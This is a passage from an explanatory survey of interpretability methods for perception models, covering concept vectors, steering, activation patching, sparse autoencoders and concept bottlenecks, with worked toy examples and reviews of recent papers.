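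The diagnosis shows where the failure occurs but doesn't fully explain why. One possible cause is that the models choose from about 150,000 words and word fragments, so fragments such as "tw" may take probability away from "two". The researchers trained a small classifier on the models' scores for all of these words and fragments, and in several cases it closed most of the gap by using words similar to the right answer. For InternVL3.5's blinker problem, the classifier helped only slightly, and the words it used had nothing to do with left or right.

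Whether a model shows a cognitive failure also depends on how it is queried. Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL identified every blinker correctly when the prompt listed the possible answers. When the researchers left out the list and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right", accuracy fell to 50 and 52 per cent respectively. The crosswalk detector has no prompt, so the comparison is simpler. If a probe on a late layer finds the person in the dark but the detector doesn't report her, the fault lies after that layer.

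### Concept activation vectors

An engineer may also want to know whether the direction found by a probe influences the output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a test for this called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, the engineer collects a few dozen images of striped things and a set of random images, then trains a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. The probe's weights, scaled to a length of 1, are the concept activation vector **v**, which points from the side without stripes to the side with them.

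She then takes images of zebras and calculates how the zebra score would change if the activations moved a tiny step along **v**. If *F*(**h**) is the score before its conversion to a probability, the sensitivity is

*S* = ∇*F*(**h**) · **v**

where the gradient ∇*F* lists how steeply the score rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive in 90 of 100 images, the score is 0.9.

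Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In the networks they tested, the colour red mattered for classifying fire engines and stripes for classifying zebras.

TCAV gives better evidence of use than a probe because it involves the model's output, but it counts only the sign of the effect. For example, the toy detector from the discussion of probes, σ(4*h*₁ − 2), has a score of 4*h*₁ − 2 before the sigmoid, so the gradient of that score is (4, 0). The pedestrian direction (1, 0) therefore has a sensitivity of 4 on every image and a TCAV score of 1, while the darkness direction (0, 1) has a sensitivity of exactly zero.

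Suppose the dark example images contained slightly more pedestrians than the others, so that the classifier learned (0.1, 0.995) as the direction for darkness. The sensitivity is then 0.4 on every image, and the TCAV score for darkness is also 1. Repeating the training would not expose the mistake, because the vector would tilt the same way each time, but the average size of *S* would, because 0.4 is a tenth of the value for pedestrians. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on adversarial attacks against concept-based tools, describes a version of TCAV that uses this average. Counterfactual images would prevent the tilt.

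In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (2023), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues calculated concept vectors for legs, heads and torsos in three object detectors of different designs. The detectors represented similar concepts at a similar relative depth, regardless of how many layers they had. The researchers measured how closely the activations of test images aligned with each vector, but not whether the concepts affected the detections, so their result concerns what the detectors encode and not what they use.

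### Removing or adding a direction

A gradient describes only a tiny step. To see what happens without the concept altogether, an engineer can remove its direction from the activations and let the remaining layers compute the output as usual. If **v** has a length of 1, the new activations are

**h**′ = **h** − (**v** · **h**)**v**

The dot product measures how far the activations extend along **v**. Subtracting that amount leaves nothing along **v** and doesn't affect any perpendicular direction. In the toy detector, take an image with both a pedestrian and darkness, so that **h** = (1, 1):

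| Direction removed | New activations | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0.88 |
| Darkness, (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.88 |
| Pedestrian evidence, (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.12 |
| Tilted darkness, (0.1, 0.995) | (0.89, −0.09) | 0.83 |

The detection disappears only when the pedestrian evidence is removed. Removing the tilted darkness direction has a small effect because pedestrian evidence is mixed into it. The test's accuracy therefore depends on how well the direction isolates the named concept.

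Engineers can also add a multiple of **v** to the activations, which is called steering. Theodoridis and colleagues did this with the directions their probes had learned. They had each model describe an image with and without shifting the activations towards a different state of the concept. For one image, Ovis2.5 first described a person crossing a rural road with a red barn, cornfields and a stop sign. When steered towards "no person", it no longer mentioned the person and still described the barn and cornfields, but it changed the stop sign to a yield sign.

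They tested steering on 50 images per model and image set, excluding images for which the model's original description did not mention the concept. They counted steering as successful if at least one of five strengths changed the description as intended and left the rest accurate. The success rate was 94 to 100 per cent for the presence of a pedestrian and 76.6 to 100 per cent for the blinker. For pedestrian counts, it was at least 73.9 per cent in five of the six models. In the sixth, DriveFusionQA, steering changed the count in only 3 of 38 cases, although probes could read the count from the model's activations. Steering did not work for orientation, for which the probes had never found a good direction.

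These results show that most of the directions can change how a model describes an image. They are weaker evidence that the model normally uses those directions. For example, steering InternVL3.5 reversed the blinker in 26 of 31 descriptions, yet the model answered direct questions about the blinker no better than chance. The two tests used different prompts, which might explain part of the discrepancy. The researchers also counted the best result from five steering strengths and did not report a comparison with random directions.

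### Activation patching

Removing a direction sets one component of the activations to zero, which does not necessarily mean that the concept is absent. Suppose a detector's activations extend 5 units along **v** when there is a pedestrian and 3 units when there isn't. The detector then never computes a value of zero. Activation patching avoids this problem by using values from a real image.

The engineer runs the detector on a base image, such as a crosswalk with a pedestrian, and on a source image, such as the same crosswalk without one. She then runs the base image again, but replaces some of its activations with those from the source image. If **h**_b and **h**_s are the two sets of activations at one location, the effect of copying all of them is

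effect = *F*(**h**_s) − *F*(**h**_b)

Here *F* stands for the rest of the network running on the base image, with only this location changed. To copy only what lies along a concept direction, she uses

**h**′ = **h**_b + (**v** · (**h**_s − **h**_b))**v**

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying a layer's activations at every position reproduces the source image's output exactly if later layers take no other input. The engineer can copy smaller parts to measure how much of the difference in output passes through each. If the detection disappears when she replaces the activations of a few patches around the pedestrian, the detection depends on those activations.

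Patching every part of a network separately takes many runs. Attribution patching is a cheap approximation that uses the gradient instead:

effect ≈ ∇*F*(**h**_b) · (**h**_s − **h**_b)

A single gradient calculation on the base image gives an estimate for every location. The estimate is exact if the score is linear but can be poor otherwise. When the toy detector's activations change from (1, 1) to (0, 1), its score before the sigmoid falls by 4, as the gradient predicts. The probability falls by 0.76, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.42 because the sigmoid is curved. Engineers can use the approximation to find promising locations and then confirm those with real patches.

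### False alarms beside an excavator

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, combined these methods to find out why vision-language models raise so many false alarms on construction sites. The models had to answer HAZARD or SAFE based on whether a worker stood close enough to an excavator to risk being hit. Zhou edited site photographs to make 355 sets of three versions: one with a worker near the excavator, one with the same worker far from it, and one with no worker.

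A score above zero favours HAZARD:

| Version of the scene | Qwen2.5-VL score | Qwen2.5-VL answers HAZARD (%) | InternVL3.5 score | InternVL3.5 answers HAZARD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.79 | 11.0 | 4.77 | 100 |
| Worker far away | 0.69 | 76.1 | 8.03 | 100 |
| Worker nearby | 1.31 | 84.8 | 9.06 | 100 |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by 1.48, and moving that worker into the danger zone raised it by another 0.62. The worker's presence therefore affected the score 2.4 times as much as the worker's position, although the position is what makes the scene dangerous. The ratio was 3.2 for InternVL3.5, a larger version of the model in the driving study. Qwen2.5-VL raised an alarm about two-thirds of the time even in the quarter of far images with the most distant workers.

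Both models encoded distance. Linear probes on their activations distinguished near from far workers in held-out scenes with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.91 for InternVL3.5, while the models' answer scores reached only 0.68 and 0.63. When Zhou swapped the activations at the end of the prompt between near and far images, the difference between Qwen2.5-VL's scores reversed in every late layer. The information about distance reached the answer, but the association between workers, excavators and danger outweighed it.

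This makes "used" a matter of degree. Qwen2.5-VL encodes and uses the distance, so the distance is a tracked concept by the usual definition, but it has too little influence to prevent most false alarms. If the crosswalk detector used the pedestrian concept but gave more weight to the stripes, an engineer could detect this by comparing the effects of adding the pedestrian and adding the stripes.

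The evidence from unedited photographs is less clear. Zhou tested Qwen2.5-VL on 70 photographs in which a worker was inside an excavator's operating radius and 70 in which the workers and the excavator were safely apart. It flagged 65 of the dangerous scenes but cleared only 8 of the safe ones, so the editing did not cause the false alarms. The distance probe's AUROC on these photographs was 0.521, which is close to chance. Zhou attributes this to the probe's narrow training data, since real sites have several workers, varied viewpoints and partly hidden people. Another possible explanation is that the model encodes distance poorly in such scenes, in which case its failure there would be partly perceptual.

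Correcting the model was harder than diagnosing it. A probe could distinguish false alarms from correctly cleared far images with an AUROC of 0.795, but steering against the probe's direction changed the share of far images cleared by only 0.3 percentage points. When Zhou steered along a different direction, and only on images that the distance probe judged to be far, the share cleared rose to 57.5 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent for a stricter alarm threshold that caught the same share of near images. This method depends on the distance probe, so it would probably not work on ordinary site photographs yet.

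### What interventions can get wrong

An intervention can create activations that no image would produce. Suppose that all natural activations for a class lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), and that (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) are two of them. If an engineer replaces the 0.3 in the first point with the 0.9 from the same position in the second, she gets (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from (0, 0). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that exhaustive patching of this kind must eventually produce such points, and reports similar departures from natural activations with three popular intervention methods. The later layers were never trained on these activations, so their response may reveal little about how the network handles real images.

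One reply is to measure how unusual the changed activations are. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the responses of language models, does this with the Mahalanobis distance:

*D* = √((**h** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**h** − **μ**))

Here **μ** is the mean of the natural activations and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The library flags a patch if *D* is above 2. A flagged patch counts as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output, and as a possible false result otherwise. Distances grow with the number of activations, so an engineer should set the threshold from the *D* values of natural images. With 2,048 activations in a bell-shaped distribution, even a typical natural image has a *D* of about 45.

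Redundant pathways can cause the opposite mistake, making a concept seem unused when the network relies on it. Suppose a detector has a second copy of the pedestrian evidence, *h*₃, and computes σ(4 · max(*h*₁, *h*₃) − 2). If both copies equal 1, removing either one leaves the score at 0.88, and the score falls to 0.12 only when the engineer removes both. Zhou found no single neuron or group of attention heads (the components that move information between positions) whose removal selectively cleared the far images. The cause might be spread across the network, or other pathways might have compensated for the removed component. As Zhou notes, removing a component shows what a model can do without it, which may differ from what the model normally does.

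An engineer can guard against this by patching a whole layer first and then narrowing the patch step by step. No pathway can bypass a whole layer if each layer takes input only from the one before it. If patching the whole layer has an effect but patching any single part does not, the concept is redundant or spread across several parts.

A direction can also change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a very small network. In a version for pedestrians, the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. Both *h*₁ and *h*₃ equal 1 when there is a pedestrian, but *h*₁ has no connection to the output. *h*₂ is zero on every real image, so the output on those images depends only on *h*₃.

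With a pedestrian, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Without one, they are (0, 0, 0) and the output is 0. Suppose an engineer patches the first image's activations with the second's along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The activations become (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output falls to 0, as it would if she had patched *h*₃. But *h*₁ has no effect on the output and *h*₂ is never active without patching, so she would be wrong to conclude that the network represents pedestrians along this direction.

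The paper proposes removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, then patching again. Here that leaves only *h*₂, which is zero in both images, so the effect disappears, which shows that the first result was a mistake. If the effect had stayed about the same, that would have been evidence that the pathway was real. Researchers disagree about how often such mistakes occur in large networks. Tanyel and Ayvaz mention one published case that some researchers, but not others, attribute to a dormant pathway.

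They also offer a more general check. If an engineer splits the activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, at least approximately, to the effect of patching them all. In the small network, the effects are −1 for the misleading direction, +1 for the direction perpendicular to it in the *h*₁–*h*₂ plane, and −1 for *h*₃, which total −1, the same as for patching everything. A single part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts shift the output in the opposite direction.

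Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this is common when researchers train a direction to change the output as much as possible. In a language model judging film reviews, one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole set of activations. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of copying the whole set. They recommend reporting that effect alongside the effect of any learned direction, and not treating a larger effect as stronger evidence. Probe directions are less prone to this problem because their training doesn't involve the model's output, but choosing the most effective of several steering strengths could reintroduce it.

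The engineer can also check a patching result by editing the image, for example by erasing the stripes. The network then computes all its own activations, and every pathway receives the change. Such an edit can't show where in the network the stripes matter, and it may introduce new cues or spoil the scene. Only 80 of the first 500 pairs that Zhou generated passed inspection; the rest failed mostly because the pasted worker was too small to identify.

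## Can a model's own concepts be found without naming them in advance?

Tests for named concepts can't reveal that the crosswalk detector also responds to wet tarmac if nobody has thought to test for it. Some researchers therefore first split a model's activations into parts, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and then look for names for those parts.

### What a prepared list leaves out

A good list of named concepts can already help detect a classifier's failures. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) used one to monitor CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP can score how well any phrase fits an image, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with each category's name. The monitor, ORCA, also compares the photograph with a list of visual concepts for each category, which for a camel might include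 "humps on back" and "shaggy coat". For small sets of categories, the researchers asked the language model GPT-3.5 for candidate concepts and picked ten per category by hand. For larger sets, they took concepts from an existing collection.

If each category has *K* concepts, ORCA takes the *K* concepts with the highest scores across all categories. In its simplest version, it predicts the category that owns most of them, with

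confidence = (top concepts that belong to the predicted category) / *K*

If seven of the top ten concepts belong to "ship", the confidence is 0.7. A mixture of concepts from several categories gives low confidence, which is a warning of failure.

ORCA improved only slightly on CLIP's ordinary confidence. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a version of ORCA that gives more weight to higher-ranked concepts reached an AUROC of 0.809, against CLIP's 0.794. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of correct classifications, the simple version of ORCA accepted 69 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 73 per cent for ordinary confidence.

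In one example, CLIP mistook a ship for a car. The top concepts included "road vehicle" and "four wheels" for car and "trailer" for truck. Nguyen and colleagues blame a road in the picture. This is plausible, but none of these concepts refers to the road itself, so a person still had to look at the picture to supply that explanation.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after converting it into another form. The input here is the list of activations **h** from one layer of a perception model, whose weights stay frozen. The encoder converts **h** into a list of feature values **a**:

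**a** = ReLU(*W*ₑ**h** + **b**ₑ)

*W*ₑ and **b**ₑ are learned weights and biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. There are usually many more features than activations, because a network may store more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this as long as few of the concepts occur at once. This hypothesis would explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

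**ĥ** = *W*_d**a** + **b**_d

Each column of *W*_d is a direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds up the results.

Training minimises the loss

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ|*a*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. Many researchers replace the penalty with TopK, a fixed rule that keeps the *K* largest feature values and sets the rest to zero, and neither version needs labels.

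Suppose a layer has two activations, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If **h** = (3, 4), the decoder can rebuild it as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. With TopK and *K* = 1, an encoder whose weights match the three directions would compute 3, 4 and 5 and keep only the 5.

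The features are numbered but not yet named. To name one, a researcher sorts a collection of images by the feature's value and looks at the highest-ranked ones. If the top ten all show acoustic guitars, she calls it the guitar feature. Many SAEs process each image patch separately, so she can also see where in the image the feature is active.

When engineers name a feature, they can confuse concepts that appear together, as they can with probes. If the ten images that activate a feature most strongly all show people on crosswalks, the feature might represent the people, the stripes or the combination. But the engineer can test these possibilities with counterfactual images, so an SAE is most useful as a source of hypotheses. For example, she might find a feature whose strongest images have only wet tarmac in common, and learn from an intervention that the feature raises the detector's pedestrian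 score.

### Predicting CLIP's errors from 49,152 features

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) built a failure monitor on SAE features. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on activations from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. For each image, the monitor averages each feature's value over all patches, keeps the 300 largest, which differ from image to image, and sets the others to zero. A five-layer network then predicts whether CLIP's classification is correct and, if not, whether the error occurred on an ordinary image, a corrupted image or one altered by an attacker.

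The researchers first trained the SAE to reconstruct activations from ImageNet. They then froze it and trained the five-layer network on examples of correct and wrong classifications. Finally, they trained both together on further examples so that the features could adapt to predicting failure.

The table gives the AUROC for telling correct from wrong classifications. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories.

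| Monitor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA, rank-weighted version | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.605 |
| SuperMentor, a network trained on the images | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |
| CLIP's raw activations | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| SAE features, without the last training stage | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| FailSAE, all three stages | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

FailSAE did best on all three, but the comparison with ORCA is uneven. ORCA scored far below the 0.809 reported for ImageNet in its own paper because this test included corrupted and attacked images. ORCA also isn't trained on failures, whereas FailSAE was trained on images corrupted and attacked in similar ways to the test images. The result therefore doesn't show that features discovered by a network are generally better than predefined concepts. SuperMentor is a fairer comparison because it also learns from failures, and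 it scored only 0.022 to 0.050 below FailSAE without using CLIP's activations.

A person would struggle to name most of this monitor's strongest features from the categories of their images. Ma, Liu and Zhu ranked the features by average strength and examined the top 5 per cent, or 2,458 features. For 627 of these (25.5 per cent), the ten images that activated the feature most strongly shared a concept tied to a category, such as monarch butterflies or pool tables. The share was 18.6 per cent for an SAE without failure training. Some of the monitor's other features may represent a texture or a style, which this criterion excludes.

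Even if every feature had a name, the five-layer network that takes them as input would still be a black box. An engineer could see that "guitar" and "wooden floor" were active, but not how the network combined them with 298 other values to predict an error. A linear classifier would at least give her one weight per feature.

The features that are active most often differ between images CLIP classifies correctly and images it gets wrong. Ma, Liu and Zhu listed the 1,000 features that were active most often on correctly classified images, and 703 of them were specific to a category. For ordinary images that CLIP got wrong, the number was 586. When they corrupted pictures of triumphal arches, for example, a feature for the underside of an arch dropped out of the list. But this is an average over many images. It may only mean that unclear pictures activate fewer specific features, which doesn't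 explain why CLIP got any particular picture wrong.

The researchers also used the features to correct an error. CLIP had classified a truck as an automobile, and the monitor had flagged the mistake. They set the features associated with "automobile" to zero and ran CLIP again, with the option of removing more features until the monitor accepted the answer. CLIP then answered "truck". This is a single example, and it is weak evidence about the cause of the mistake, because repeatedly removing evidence for the predicted category will probably change the prediction eventually, whatever the cause.

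### Weak tumour features behind a tumour mask

A segmentation model assigns a category to every pixel. In medicine, it might mark the pixels of a scan that belong to a tumour, and doctors call the marked area a mask. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, predicted when such masks were wrong. They measured the quality of a mask with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2|*P* ∩ *T*| / (|*P*| + |*T*|)

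*P* is the set of pixels the model marked, and *T* is the set of true tumour pixels. If each contains 100 pixels and they share 60, the Dice coefficient is 0.6. A mask counted as a failure if its Dice coefficient was at or below a chosen threshold.

The researchers adapted MedSAM, a general segmentation model for medical images, to prostate and pancreatic cancer. They trained a separate SAE with 1,536 features on each of six layers. A classifier made of many small decision trees then predicted failure from all 9,216 feature values.

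On average, failures activated fewer features than successes, and more weakly. In one pair of prostate scans, features for two zones of the prostate were active in both, but a tumour feature was strongly active only in the scan with the correct mask. In the other scan, the model drew a tumour even though that feature was barely active. This is more informative than an ordinary alarm because it suggests that the model based the mask on something other than what usually activates the tumour feature.

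To name the features, the researchers compared the area where each was active with structures that people had outlined on the scans. They gave a feature a structure's name if the intersection over union of the two areas was at least 0.5. Two radiologists reviewed a selection of the names and agreed with all of them. This is stronger evidence than a glance at ten images, but the method can only name features that match structures someone has outlined. Some of the most predictive features had no meaning that a person could interpret.

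The classifier was trained on one collection of prostate scans and tested on another, Prostate158, where it reached an AUROC of 0.736, against 0.531 for the best of four confidence measures. The test shows that the features carry more information about failure than simple confidence scores do. But the researchers didn't train a classifier on the raw activations or on a full description of the masks, so the SAEs may not have been necessary. In Advani and colleagues' audit of driving models, a trained output monitor matched or beat the activations. Some of the failure labels also came from scans MedSAM had trained on, where its mistakes may not be typical.

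Ma, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures which concepts occur, but not what causes the output. They used it to repair masks by deleting patches with a high predicted risk of failure. This can remove a falsely marked tumour but can't add one that the model missed.

### Suppressing features in a driving model

A stronger test of a feature is to change it and see how the model behaves. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, did this in models that go directly from sensor data to a planned path. One of them, GTRS, predicts several scores for each path in a fixed set, such as progress, collision avoidance and traffic-light compliance, and chooses the path with the best combination. The researchers inserted an SAE just before this scoring step. Their results therefore concern how a planner scores paths rather than how a perception module detects people or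 lanes, although the activations at that point also carry information about the scene.

The researchers chose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 256 features and kept 64 of them active for each path. Larger SAEs tended to spread information about the vehicle's speed and acceleration over several features, and the researchers worried that larger SAEs might memorise individual scenes. They grouped features that were active together, looked at the images that activated each group most, and found that one group responded to a car ahead.

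The features in this group affected all of GTRS's scores, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the model had learned a correlation, since a car close ahead often means there is a junction or a red light. They didn't confirm this by removing the car from otherwise identical images. Still, an engineer might well not have thought to test for this correlation, so the example shows how an SAE can suggest that a model is using a shortcut.

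They also found that removing the rear camera's images from a second model, iPad, changed none of its features. This is useful, but an engineer could have discovered it by switching off the camera and watching the planned path.

For the main intervention, the researchers set three GTRS features to zero in every scene. One had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it. They then evaluated the chosen paths on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives:

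| Measure | With the SAE | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The planner's overall score without an SAE was 0.524. Inserting one lowered the score slightly, but suppressing the three features raised it above 0.524. With those features suppressed, the planner tended to choose slower paths that stayed in the lane, so some of the gain may come from more cautious driving overall rather than from fixing a particular error.

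It is also unclear whether the gain would hold in new scenes. Motzkus and Bernhard don't describe a separate set of drives for choosing the features. If they chose them on the same scenes they used for the evaluation, the improvement is probably exaggerated. They also don't report the effect of suppressing three random features. That control matters because another of their SAEs, with 1,024 features, improved on the original model with nothing suppressed, scoring 0.552.

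The paper doesn't say what the three features represent. The researchers chose them for their effect on the scores, so they may have improved the planner without learning which mistaken concept they had removed.

### Do the features match human concepts?

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features with labels that people gave to images. The images were photographs of birds, labelled with attributes such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes, labelled with the objects in them. The SAEs worked on the activations of CLIP and DINOv2, another general-purpose image network.

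For each attribute, they looked for the feature whose activity matched it best. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of the feature's active images that have the attribute, and recall *R*, the share of images with the attribute in which the feature is active:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An SAE often splits one concept across several features. Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies, and one feature is active on 50 of them and another on the other 50. If neither is active on any other bird, each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67, but together they match the attribute perfectly. Klotz and colleagues therefore also allowed combinations of up to three features, which consistently matched attributes better than single features did.

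Some features in a large SAE will match an attribute by chance. The researchers measured this with untrained SAEs, which had random weights, and also with random activations. Trained SAEs did clearly better than both. Three established measures of SAE quality were less reliable, and one gave an untrained SAE a better score than the trained ones.

Matching attributes can still be a matter of correlation, so Klotz and colleagues made pairs of counterfactual images. An image generator changed a single attribute of a bird or removed one kind of object from a scene. The researchers then checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. For the birds, the score was

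score = Δ_added − Δ_removed

where each Δ is the average change in whether the matched features are active. If the features for stripes switch on in 60 per cent of the pairs that gain stripes, and the features for the old pattern switch off in 50 per cent, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a maximum of 2. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

On the bird images, TopK SAEs, a common type, matched the labels better as they grew to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate sizes. FailSAE has 49,152 features, 12 times as many as the largest SAE they tested. The finding may not carry over, because FailSAE's features come from a different layer and different data, but they are not necessarily more meaningful than those of an SAE with 1,000.

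Most image collections don't have such detailed labels. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether a language model could name the features instead. They cut each image into a four-by-four grid and had another model describe every square. The language model received these descriptions for five images, along with how active a feature was in each square, and proposed a name for the feature. It then used this name to predict the feature's activity in ten other images, five of which activated the feature strongly. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

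The average score varied from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE, image network and dataset. The SAE accounted for at least 89 per cent of the variance in the activations in every case, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that a feature's name predicts when it is active. Poor descriptions could explain some of the low scores, because a feature for a shade of evening light would look meaningless if no description mentioned the light. Sixteen people who tried the task on two features did worse than the language model, scoring 0.51 against its 0.66 on "branches" and 0.63 against its 0.88 on "water".

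An engineer also needs to know whether a feature belongs to the perception model or is an accident of training the SAE. In the earlier example, the three directions can reconstruct activations of (3, 4) exactly in two ways. With thousands of features, there may be many solutions that are almost equally good, and training runs that start from different random weights can arrive at different ones. Chiaburu and colleagues cite five studies that describe SAE features as unstable or fragile.

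FailSAE's AUROC varied by less than 0.01 across three runs, but consistent predictions don't show that each run found the same features, and Ma, Liu and Zhu don't report whether the features reappeared. An engineer could train several SAEs and look for features with nearly the same direction in each. If a wet-tarmac feature appeared in only one of five runs, she should want other evidence before retraining the detector because of it.

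### When plain probes do better

Every SAE that Klotz and colleagues tested on the bird images matched the attributes much worse than linear probes trained on the same activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for language models, where Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that linear probes outperformed SAEs on yes-or-no questions about unfamiliar kinds of data.

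FailSAE's ablation, which left out parts of the method, appears to contradict this, but most of FailSAE's advantage came from the last training stage. On CIFAR-10, the monitor that used CLIP's raw activations had an AUROC of 0.776, below every version with an SAE. Features from the frozen SAE raised the AUROC by 0.045, and training the SAE on failures as well raised it by another 0.118. That last stage used failure labels to reshape the SAE's features, so they no longer described only what CLIP had learned.

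The smaller gain from the frozen SAE may have a simple explanation too. FailSAE applies ReLU to each patch before averaging over the patches. If an activation is 2 in one patch and −2 in another, the plain average is 0, but the average after ReLU is 1. If the monitor on raw activations averaged them directly, it lost information that the SAE preserved. Ma, Liu and Zhu didn't test an untrained SAE, which might have preserved some of that information as well.

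The experiments also tested SAEs differently, so both results can be right. Klotz and colleagues compared a probe, which learns from labels to combine all the activations, with at most three features that had formed without labels. FailSAE's five-layer network could combine 300 features and learned from labels. A probe is probably the better choice for a concept that an engineer can already name and label. An SAE is worth the trouble when she doesn't know what to look for, and she can then train a probe for a concept she finds with it.

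### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that probes and SAEs can both fail when familiar concepts occur in a new combination. In the crosswalk example, this could be a person under a street lamp with no crosswalk nearby.

Suppose a layer has two activations but represents three concepts. A person adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activations, a crosswalk adds (0, 1) and a lamp adds (1, 0). An engineer trains a probe to detect people, using scenes of people on unlit crosswalks and scenes of empty, lit crosswalks. The boundary halfway between the two groups' activations gives the weights (−0.4, 0.8) and the bias −0.8, and the probe reports a person if the weighted sum plus the bias is above zero.

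| Scene | Activations | Probe's total | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on an unlit crosswalk (training) | (0.6, 1.8) | 0.4 | Person |
| Empty lit crosswalk (training) | (1, 1) | −0.4 | No person |
| Person under a lamp, no crosswalk (new) | (1.6, 0.8) | −0.8 | No person |

The probe classifies every training scene correctly but misses the person in the new one. More varied training scenes wouldn't fully solve the problem. The four scenes without a person, from an empty dark road to an empty lit crosswalk, form the corners of a square, and the point for a person alone, (0.6, 0.8), lies inside it. No straight line can separate that point from all four corners. Yet each of the eight possible combinations of concepts produces different activations, so someone who knew the three directions could work out which concepts were present.

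An SAE is supposed to find those directions, but in this case the sparsity penalty favors features that merge them. The penalty is 2λ for each training scene if the SAE represents it as the sum of two concepts, but only 1.90λ and 1.41λ if it uses one merged feature for "person on a crosswalk" and another for "empty lit crosswalk". In the new scene, the best reconstruction from these merged features uses "empty lit crosswalk" alone, so the SAE would represent the person under the lamp as an empty crosswalk.

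The theory behind the argument concerns how many activations a layer needs. If it represents *n* concepts, of which *k* are present at a time, a suitable non-linear method needs a number of activations roughly proportional to

*k* ln(*n*/*k*)

For a linear method, the requirement is roughly proportional to

(*k*² / ln *k*) ln(*n*/*k*)

For a million concepts with 100 present at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate these requirements at about 920 and 20,000 activations. A typical layer of a large language model has 4,096, which is enough for the first but not the second.

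An SAE's encoder is non-linear, but it is fixed after training and may be tuned to the combinations it has seen. The researchers therefore replaced it with an algorithm called FISTA, which searches for the best sparse description of each input separately. This did not close the gap when FISTA used the directions the SAE had learned. The researchers also knew the true directions, because they had generated the data, and FISTA used these to recover the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations. They conclude that the main problem is learning the right directions, and that no method they tested did this reliably when there were many concepts.

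The evidence comes from artificial data and two language models, so it doesn't show how often perception models have this problem. To test her own model for it, an engineer could train the probe or the SAE without any images that show a person under a lamp but no crosswalk, then check whether either one detects the person in those images.

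## Does forcing a model to decide through named concepts explain it?

Probes and sparse autoencoders examine a network after training, so an engineer still has to find out whether the network uses what they reveal. She can avoid this problem by building the network so that its output depends only on scores for a list of named concepts. She then knows exactly which scores produced an output, but not necessarily what produced the scores or whether they measure the concepts they are named after.

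### From image to concepts to output

A network that decides through named concepts is called a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, credit Koh and colleagues with showing in 2020 that engineers can turn any neural classifier into a CBM. One early CBM grades disease in knee X-rays. Its first part scores each sign a doctor would look for, such as bony growths on the thigh bone, and its second part computes the grade from those scores alone.

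Suppose the crosswalk detector had a bottleneck with three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and computed the probability of a pedestrian as

*p* = σ(3·head + 3·torso + 3·leg − 5)

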